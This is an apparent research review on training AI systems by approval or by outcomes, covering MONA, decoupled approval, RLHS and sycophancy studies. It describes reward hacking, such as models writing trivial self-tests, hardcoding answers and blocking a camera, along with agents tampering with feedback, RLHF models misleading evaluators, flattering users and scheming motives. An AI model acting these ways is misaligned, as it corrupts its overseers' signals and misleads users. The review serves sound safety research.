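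This differs from adding up the original ratings, which made flattery the better choice. Some developers score each step of a task by how likely the task is to succeed from there, then train the model on the sum of these scores. Jia and colleagues prove that training on this sum, without the subtraction, can lead to the wrong policy. For example, suppose a model can finish a task now for a reward of 1, or wait and finish on the next step for 0.9. A supervisor who rates each step by the final result she expects gives 1 for finishing now. She gives 0.9 for waiting and another 0.9 for finishing later, so waiting gets the higher total, 1.8 to 1, even though it earns a smaller reward.

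One-step training on the same ratings gets this right, since 1 is more than 0.9. Summing also works if the supervisor first subtracts how well the task was already expected to go. The difference is called the step's advantage, and Jia and colleagues prove that an accurate advantage function leads to the same best policy as the original reward. A forward-looking rating is therefore good for choosing one action at a time but can mislead when it is added to others. Training on whole conversations has this problem if it sums or averages such ratings across replies, even if every rating is accurate.

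Ngo's conversion assumes that the agent can't alter $M$. Ngo accepted that the two kinds of training differ if the agent can tamper with its feedback, because a far-sighted agent then has a reason to seek out the moments when its feedback is inflated. The MONA paper later proved a theorem about incentives of this kind. Alex Turner objected that the converted reward generally has to depend on the action as well as the resulting state, so the conversion doesn't turn approval into a reward for outcomes. For example, a checker that looks only at the final program can't, in general, reproduce an overseer's opinion of how the model produced it.

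### Ngo's objections

Ngo used the conversion to argue that one-step training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback is that the supervisor must foresee an action's consequences. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, developers only needed a simple rule for who had won. He thought that needing to understand the merits of every move would have set the project back by years or decades. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor who is unsure about an email can give it no reward at first, then reward the agent once the reply shows how good the email was.

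As for safety, a model trained one step at a time can still plan far ahead. If the supervisor's approval reflects an action's long-term value, the model has to work out that value to predict her approval, and planning is a good way to do that. Ngo treated approval-directed agents as an example of a way of thinking, and said nobody had shown that one-step training was necessary to produce it.

Ngo also doubted that a short horizon protects the supervisor from manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its planned ending contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, her prediction will include the propaganda, which may persuade her to reward the plan. If she can't predict it in detail, she also can't reward good plans that depend on details,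 such as making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them. Ngo thought it unlikely that her predictions would be detailed enough for the rocket but too vague to include the propaganda.

This argument is strongest for long projects. It is weaker for a task like writing a bill program, where a rater can judge a reply without imagining the user's next hundred messages.

### Shah's reply

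Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, agreed that giving approval is harder than giving a correct reward, that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward, and that one-step training need not produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. But he argued that when feedback is imperfect, small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to do so.

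One of his examples was the well-known case of an agent that went in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Suppose that finishing is worth 1 and a scoring mistake gives 0.01 for each circle. An agent with time for a thousand circles can earn 10 by never finishing. If the same mistake gets into a supervisor's approval, it raises her rating for turning back into the circle from 0.1 to 0.11. She rates steering towards the finish at 0.9, so the agent still does that.

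The protection depends on the gap between the two ratings. If one circle delays the finish so little that a careful supervisor would rate it only 0.005 lower, a rating error of 0.01 is enough to make the agent choose it, and the same can happen on every later circle. Approval therefore protects well against behaviour that looks bad at each step, but poorly against a long series of steps that each look almost harmless. A supervisor could account for this by remembering the previous circles, but she would then have to judge the pattern as well as the step.

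Ngo replied that the relevant error is in how the supervisor arrives at her ratings, and one such error can affect many of them. He imagined a supervisor who approves of an agent's actions whenever she expects them to lead to more berries. If she is right about what leads to berries, the agent also learns to gather power, just as it would if rewarded for the berries themselves. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo responded that a supervisor who notices this could just as well give the agent a negative reward.

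Shah also suggested that a supervisor could watch a complete run before rating each action separately. This is hindsight approval with a short horizon, and it makes her job easier. But as Ngo pointed out, if the early actions have manipulated her by the time she rates them, she will approve of all the actions. The agent then has the same incentive to manipulate her as it would with a long horizon.

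By the end, Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that their dispute was over whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. If they can't, approval is just a reward that someone has worked out in advance, and Ngo saw little reason not to wait and look at the actual consequences. Shah thought people could judge actions in other ways when the overseer is more capable than the agent, which methods such as amplification and debate are meant to achieve. He accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo thought the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

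The short horizon of chat RLHF stops errors in the ratings of separate replies from adding up to an incentive for a long-term scheme, but it can't correct a large error about a single reply, such as the 0.9 that reply C got for wrong code. InstructGPT's labellers had little time and no recorded AI help, so they were not the more capable overseers that Shah had in mind.

### One score at the end or one for each step

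Researchers who study reasoning models make a different distinction, between process supervision, which scores each step, and outcome supervision, which gives a single score for the complete attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the process reward is the sum of the step scores, each of which can depend on all the reasoning up to that step.

Process and outcome supervision don't correspond to approval and results. Jia and colleagues classify RLHF as outcome supervision because raters judge whole replies, not the steps within them. By their definition, chat models had outcome supervision from the start and still have it when a checker replaces the raters. Anyone who describes the recent change as a move from process to outcome supervision is therefore using "outcome" in another sense.

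Jia and colleagues ask how much harder it is to learn from one score than from many. They consider a fixed collection of $n$ attempts, each with $H$ steps and labelled only with its total reward. Their method has three stages:

1. Using half of the attempts, find the step-by-step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals.
2. Use these estimates to label every step in the other half.
3. Give the result to any algorithm designed for step-by-step rewards.

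Their main theorem limits how wrong the estimates can be. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true average total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its total according to the estimated rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is 10 if some state-action pair occurs ten times as often under the policy as in the data, and no other pair has a larger ratio.

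Surprisingly, the data need to cover only single steps. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the data come from random choices. Any particular sequence of 20 choices turns up about once in a million attempts, but each option at each step turns up half the time, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is only 2. Wrong step rewards can still give the right total along one route if mistakes about early steps cancel mistakes about later ones. But those mistakes won't cancel along another route to the same state, because both routes share the same possible futures.

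Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, $H$. In a follow-up on the same setting, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that learning from each attempt's total reward takes a number of attempts proportional to $H^4$, compared with a known minimum proportional to $H^3$ when every step has its own reward. For a task with 20 steps, that is roughly 20 times as many attempts. Ren and Xie prove a similar guarantee for comparisons between pairs of attempts, the kind of data that RLHF uses.

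The theorem applies less well to language models. When a model writes text token by token, the state is everything written so far, so two replies that begin differently never reach the same state. Covering single steps is then nearly as hard as covering complete replies. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result is more useful in areas such as robotics.

It also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. But one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt succeeds only when all $H$ of its steps do, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, or about a million for 20 steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is 99% reliable. On average 99 of the steps are right, but all 100 are right only 37% of the time.

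Emadi also studies how information about early steps fades before it reaches the final result. In one example, a factory process has 50 stages, and each stage keeps 85% of the signal about the earlier ones. Even with 10,000 finished items, the final test gives information about only the last 47 stages or so, and learning about earlier ones takes exponentially more data. He applies the same analysis to chains of reasoning, and says his setting falls outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage in his setting gets exponentially worse with length.

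Learning from a single score at the end can be hard even when tasks are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that gather their own data as they learn. With good coverage, a final score is again almost as useful as a score for each step. But the paper also gives examples of two-step problems that are easy to learn from step rewards, but where learning from totals takes exponentially more attempts as the number of unknown parameters grows.

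None of these findings makes approval and checked results interchangeable. The theorem compares reporting the same rewards one by one with reporting them as a total. If an overseer marks down the step where a program stores the twenty sample answers, and a checker gives that program full marks, they are reporting different rewards. More data would then only make a model better at earning whichever reward its developers chose.

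## Experiments that separate approval from outcomes

Ngo and Shah disagreed in 2020 about whether one-step training on approval makes an agent any safer. Ngo worked on relevant experiments for a DeepMind paper that same year, and Shah did so for a Google DeepMind paper in 2025. Both papers cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a forerunner. Because the researchers aimed to train agents on approval, their results help show what such training requires and how far chat RLHF already met those requirements.

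### Rating an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can interfere with how their feedback is delivered. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at every step. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts the policy using that rating alone. They call this "an instance of approval direction", so the term was already being applied to a working training algorithm two years before ChatGPT.

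Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the supervisor's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c(s')$ be the amount by which the next state $s'$ distorts any rating that arrives. An agent that receives ratings of its own actions learns to maximize

$$\delta(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[c(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

so an action that distorts the rating enough will win, however much the supervisor dislikes it. In decoupled approval, the rating is for a different action, $k$, while the distortion still comes from $a$. The expected distortion is the same for every $k$, so it can't change which action gets the highest rating.

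Suppose the supervisor would give 0.9 for doing the job and 0 for tampering with the rating form, and tampering adds 5 to whatever rating she enters next. An agent with ordinary feedback gets 0.9 for doing the job and 5 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers a fifth of the time, tampering adds 1 on average to every rating. The job then gets 1.9 and tampering gets 1, so training moves the agent towards the job. Arthur's protection against tampering works in much the same way.

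The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, so it doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, a persuasive reply that exaggerates how thoroughly it has checked the bill program improves only its own rating. Chat RLHF already had most of the protection that decoupling provides, because nobody had acted on the replies that labellers ranked, but it remained vulnerable mainly to self-aggrandizing replies.

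In the main experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The distance between two blocks determined the feedback an agent received, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from rewards no agent could alter.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
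|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from one-step approval, before any decoupling. Switching to one-step approval changes both the horizon and the kind of feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. One clue is that agents trained on one-step approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain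 from tampering, which presumably knocked into the blocks by accident.

These results are averages over only two training runs, and the supervisor in effect knew the value of every move. A human supervisor would find decoupled approval harder to give, as the paper acknowledges, because she would have to imagine what would have followed from an action the agent didn't take.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

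*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the one-step training but doesn't require a separate action for the rating. In a blog post of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that the approval part draws on Christiano's proposals. One of the team adds in the comments that they probably got the idea through Christiano or his posts.

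The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, neither of which would be enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the fact that it is off. To remove the incentive for such plans, MONA chooses action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize only

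$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer could see their value at the time.

The paper's main theorem is about which quantities the agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those it affects. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a path runs from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trained to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects every later state and reward. The agent is trained to maximize all the rewards, so it has an incentive to control all of these. Under MONA, the agent isn't trained to maximize later rewards, and approval doesn't depend on later states,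 so it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that an incentive to control present approval still includes an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how a trained model will behave, because the first step of a hack may happen to look good to the overseer, or the model may have acquired aims that the training didn't reward.

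MONA doesn't fully answer Ngo's objection that supervisors cannot foresee the value of every good action. The paper proves that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. But it says that MONA would have great difficulty producing anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top players thought was a blunder until after the game.

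### Writing easy tests

The team's main experiment with a language model lets the model partly control how its work is judged. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, receives a programming problem in plain language. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scores these tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. Gemini then writes a program, and its score is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length.

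The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores for both. Ordinary training also gave the tests credit for the program's later success, whereas MONA trained each step only on its own score.

Ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests but much worse programs, as measured by good tests the researchers had held back. In one example, the task was to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saves eight characters, which makes a difference of 0.016 points at the paper's rate of 0.002 per character. The MONA model's program did sort the list.

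Both methods scored the second step by a checked outcome, so the experiment compares training horizons, not approval with outcomes. It suggests that a checked result does less harm when training doesn't also use it to reward the choice of what to check. If so, replacing raters with a checker need not encourage multi-step hacking as long as the horizon stays short.

MONA left a loophole that the model could exploit within a single step. In some runs, the model wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. The length penalty made this a poor strategy, but the short horizon did not prevent it.

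### Blocking the camera

The team used a simpler task to vary the horizon. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 8 moves and the trick takes 20 (both numbers are invented), the agent earns 0.92 for the intended route and 1.80 for the trick.

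The researchers used a formula as the overseer. They calculated the best policy for the intended task, in which pushing in a second box loses a point, and used the estimated future success under that policy as approval. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. The trick became more common as the horizon grew.

They then added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though some horizons gave good performance without the trick even when the approval was very noisy. An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but avoided the trick better than one with very noisy approval. So in this task, the short horizon mainly kept the agent from cheating, and approval made it competent. MONA also did more than keep agents from discovering the trick, since an agent that started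 out always using it unlearned it.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that the training horizon affects how far ahead a model plans. It trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an information-gathering task. Rewarding the final result produced behaviour closest to full planning, while rewarding immediate progress produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. A third objective scored every step in a way that left the best overall policy unchanged, much like Ngo's conversion. The model still behaved like a full planner, so scoring each step doesn't by itself stop a model from planning ahead.

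*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the problem with adding up far-sighted ratings with a practical example from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key, and the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder because it was on the way to the key. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent got more total reward by staying on the top rung forever.

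### When approval came from outcomes

In MONA's third task, a model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used nationality despite a monitor meant to discourage this. The model trained with MONA did not, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

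The researchers then changed how they calculated approval for the first step. They had a frozen model complete the review and used the score of its decision as the approval. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the model went back to using nationality.

The model in training could learn how to influence the frozen model, even though the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate with it. Approval now rewarded any first step that led to a high-scoring decision, including using nationality. The incentive theorem no longer ruled this out, because approval depended on what happened after that step.

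Farquhar and colleagues therefore hold that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and not on its real consequences. They rank six ways of producing it, from roughly the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves of actions that would help her do so.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next.
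3. She leaves the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and bases her approval on the result.
5. She has the agent finish the task in a simulator and bases her approval on what happens.
6. She has the agent finish the task in reality and calculates approval from its rewards, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

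This is good evidence for a safety rule, but weaker evidence that approval should exclude observed consequences by definition. Christiano allowed hindsight in his 2014 and later essays. In the loan experiment, the "approval" was an automatic score, and nobody judged the completed review. The score rewarded what the designers wanted to prevent, so it was really an outcome reward. Hugh could have withheld his approval from the same decision because nationality had influenced it. But he would have had to notice the influence, and MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't.

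The line between predicted and observed consequences is also less clear than the rule suggests. The blog post allows approval from a prediction market, but the paper warns that traders might realise a loan summary will earn a high reward without saying that nationality is the reason. The overseer would then reward the hack without anyone having observed its consequences. But one of the team says in the discussion under the post that the overseer of a computer-using agent should probably see the immediate result of each action, mostly because this seems safe and would help avoid simple mistakes.

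Whether it is safe for an overseer to look at a result seems to depend on how the agent could have influenced it. She can learn something useful by running a bill program on bills she chose herself, but the same test could mislead her if the model chose the bills. A definition that excluded both tests would rule out some of the most careful judgements an overseer could make.

### Sycophancy and a disappointing television

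MONA cannot fix sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a single-step hack because one flattering reply can earn a high rating on its own.

This helps locate the fault in chat RLHF. Chat RLHF already resembles MONA in scoring one reply at a time, which gives it much of the same protection against schemes that extend over several replies. Flattery can arise without a longer horizon because the ratings themselves can reward it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this with a theoretical analysis that assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. Sycophancy can still carry over from people's preferences under those assumptions, so the paper attributes the problem to those preferences rather than to the reward model's mistakes.

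Sycophancy is compatible with two of the five conditions, rating actions and ignoring later ratings. It mainly suggests that raters didn't consider their ratings enough. A person with an afternoon to examine a flattering reply might well mark it down.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who predict the consequences of a reply base their predictions partly on the reply itself, so the model can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. They try to improve the rating by simulating what the user does next and how it turns out, then showing this to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

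Their main test uses a shopping assistant that can see the price and features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did, while a model trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase told the customer that none did.

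Another language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training. The researchers then tested the finished models on 200 people. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product they buy fails their requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Average in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
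|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that an immediate rating can miss serious faults, at least when the rater can't check the facts. The effect on sycophancy, measured on a separate benchmark, was much smaller. The original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the model trained with simulated outcomes 0.667, where lower is better.

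The MONA paper responds that hindsight helps with single-step hacks but can bring back multi-step ones. For future superhuman systems, it recommends basing approval on predicted consequences and using other methods, such as giving the overseer AI assistance, against single-step hacks.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the recommendations. In the shop, the assistant can persuade the customer to buy a television but can't change the television's resolution, and the utility measure reflects what the customer wanted. In the loan task, the score favoured a decision that the designers considered wrong. Seeing the outcome helped when the outcome was a trustworthy measure that the model couldn't alter. However, hindsight made almost no difference in Lang and colleagues' simulated lessons.

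Liang and colleagues still have an evaluator judge a single interaction. Their method can therefore be closer to Christiano's considered rating than ordinary chat RLHF is, even though it breaks MONA's rule about consequences.

### An overseer that has to learn

The camera experiment gave its agent approval from a policy that already solved the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with a learned overseer, made of two simple classifiers trained on examples of behaviour in the grid. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to the camera trick. The agent received the difference between the two estimates as approval.

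The best agent trained this way never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent trained with ideal approval. Heath notes that the lack of cheating may simply mean the agent had learned very little. It trained for 1,536 steps, about 1/650 as many as in the original experiment, and most of the study's settings had only one run. Also, the second classifier had learned to recognise the trick, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise it.

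The paper also confirms the original contrast between ordinary training, which used the trick 91.5% of the time, and MONA, which never did. However, it takes these figures from data the MONA team released and does not fully repeat the neural-network training. There seems to be no full independent replication of MONA's language-model experiments.

### From two steps to production

MONA's language-model tasks have only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make hacking easy to observe. In the test-writing task, they told the model it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much. The amount of hacking in these tasks therefore doesn't show how common hacking is in production training. One team member said they tried more realistic settings but had great difficulty getting even ordinary multi-step training to work.

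Ordinary training also doesn't always find a hack that would increase reward. The team built a simulated auction in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried various ways of coordinating but never settled on one, and the results were inconclusive.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases. The review calls the finding striking but notes that this sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

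MONA's developers advised against using it on 2025 systems, because the risks were still limited and the method would probably reduce performance somewhat. A production agent may take hundreds of steps on a software project, and an overseer would have to recognise useful early steps without waiting for the result. These experiments can't show whether people could do that well enough, because the training ratings in the studies of decoupled approval, MONA, simulated hindsight and learned approval all came from formulas or other models rather than people.

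## Whether trained chat models choose by predicted approval

Even careful ratings don't settle how a trained model picks its replies. A finished chat model normally answers without the reward model, so predicted approval can guide its replies only if the chat model's own network makes the prediction.

### Three ways to earn the same ratings

Suppose raters have always liked explanations of the bill bug that go through the code line by line, and the trained model now writes them. It may be predicting a rater's opinion, or just following a habit that raters liked. It may also be aiming at something else that usually went with high ratings, such as the user's understanding or its own public release.

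These models would score equally well in training but behave differently once circumstances changed. The first possibility also covers two designs. Arthur chooses actions by what Hugh would say if asked, whereas another model might choose them by the score it expects to actually receive.

| What guides the model | It learns that raters now prefer a one-line fix | It is sure that nobody will rate the reply |
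|---|---|---|
| The overseer's opinion, if asked | Switches if the overseer would prefer that too | Acts as if the overseer had been asked |
| The score it expects to get | Switches | Has no reason to prefer either reply |
| Habit | Keeps explaining line by line | Keeps explaining line by line |
| The user's understanding | Keeps explaining if that helps the user | Keeps explaining if that helps the user |
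| Its own release | Switches if that makes release likelier | Does whatever else serves its aim |

On the strict reading, a model is approval-directed only if it chooses actions by predicting the overseer's opinion of them. A model that predicts a hurried contractor's opinion is still approval-directed, but with a poor overseer. A model that chooses actions to maximize the score itself has a different design, because it would also gain by tampering with the score.

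### Turner's case for habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against the assumption, once common among AI safety researchers, that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. The essay is about the family of training methods that includes PPO, a common choice for RLHF. In these methods, training uses reward, a number, to make some computations in the network more likely to recur. Nothing in the procedure requires the network to represent or want that number.

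In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at the time, so each press strengthens rules such as grabbing trash when it is in view. The robot may later work out that the button presses change its network. But training has never rewarded it for thinking about the button, so it has no motive to seize the button. Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to learn to pursue reward than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to learn to pursue blue walls.

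Turner rejects the argument that models will seek reward because training selects for it, noting that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Christiano used the same comparison in 2014 to question whether selection would produce approval-directed agents. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If raters always liked polite, well-organised replies, a chat model could become polite and well organised without ever considering the raters.

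Christiano disagreed in the comments. He wrote that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select the reward-predicting policy over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that if human ratings always differ a little from every other target, a model trained on them can nearly always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes answered that a slight advantage may not be enough, because other features of training can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

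Christiano's expectation fits his later view that gradient descent could produce approval-directed agents. But the hope and the worry rest on the same mechanism, because such a model learns to predict whatever ratings it was trained on, whether or not the raters considered them carefully.

Turner's robot also starts with no information about reward. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and human raters before anyone rates its first reply, so it may produce some reasoning about raters that later training can strengthen. Turner did not analyse the effect of this earlier training in his 2022 essay. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a model's main aim.

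### Which motives training would keep

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combine the two sides. They treat a trained model as a mixture of computations, each of which gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

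- A reward-seeker, or more generally a "fitness-seeker", wants the reward itself or something close to it, such as influence over how the released model behaves.
- A schemer wants something that being released would help it achieve later, so it earns reward as a means to that.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives and habits that together happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour.

A model with the motives its developers intend often gets less than the maximum reward. If a reward model overrates confident answers, a model that tries only to help the user will sometimes score lower than one that also exploits this error. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the maximum. They point out that current models stay fairly close to what they learned from human text, partly because many tricks that would have raised their reward never come up in training.

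Varied training favours reward-seeking, because a model that can work out what the grader wants does well on a new kind of task straight away, while one with only narrow habits does badly. A small set of reward functions favours a kludge, or patchwork of motives, because a few motives are enough to cover them all. Chat RLHF on its own looks more like the second case, because one reward model scores every sort of reply. But the prompts are very varied and raters' tastes differ by subject, so chat training could still produce a model that predicts ratings.

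Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a test in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. A model that wanted influence after release would refuse, to stay in favour. Acting now to gain influence later would break the fourth condition of approval-direction, whereas a reward-seeker could in principle care only about the present reply. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out an important factor, which is how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

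### Flattery in the ratings

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reports sycophantic behaviour in several AI assistants trained on human feedback. To look for the origin of this sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues described pairs of replies from Anthropic's published helpfulness data by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's existing beliefs, and they also preferred truthful replies.

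Later work has narrowed this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other collections with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were a little more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect varied in size between datasets. The largest margins in favour of agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree also depended on the subject, how open the user was to correction and how the ratings were collected.

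A model that chooses replies by predicting ratings should agree with users more where raters reward agreement and less where they don't. A single broad habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern, but a set of narrower habits could. A model has to work out what users believe in order to agree with them, but that is different from predicting what they will think of its reply. Flattery in the data and in the assistants is therefore good evidence that training passes on raters' tastes, but poor evidence about whether it does so by teaching models to predict approval.

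### Answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, models read passages of about 5,000 tokens, answered questions with two options, and argued for their choices. In the other, they wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The team first trained small models to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. People judged the models' output on 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning.

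In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. After training, people approved of more answers in every setting, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
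| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training with the reward model specific to the reading task raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. That reward model had learned from people who were told to do their best without a time limit, so giving raters more time didn't prevent the problem. But Christiano wanted an overseer to have more help and information than unlimited time alone provides.

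The programming result is weaker evidence about approval than the paper's title suggests. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own, and it matched their verdicts almost as well as they matched one another's. But no person rated anything during this training, so it was outcome-based reinforcement learning with a weak checker. The resulting programs still fooled people, which shows that a weak checker and a hurried rater can reward the same faults.

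In the reading task, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence. In programming, they wrote less readable code that contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. A model could do this by predicting how its evaluators would respond, but it could also do it out of habit, since training directly rewarded arguments and programs with these features. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models. Those models may have had no internal marker for deception, or one that the detector had not learned to recognise.

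### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a larger case the following year, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

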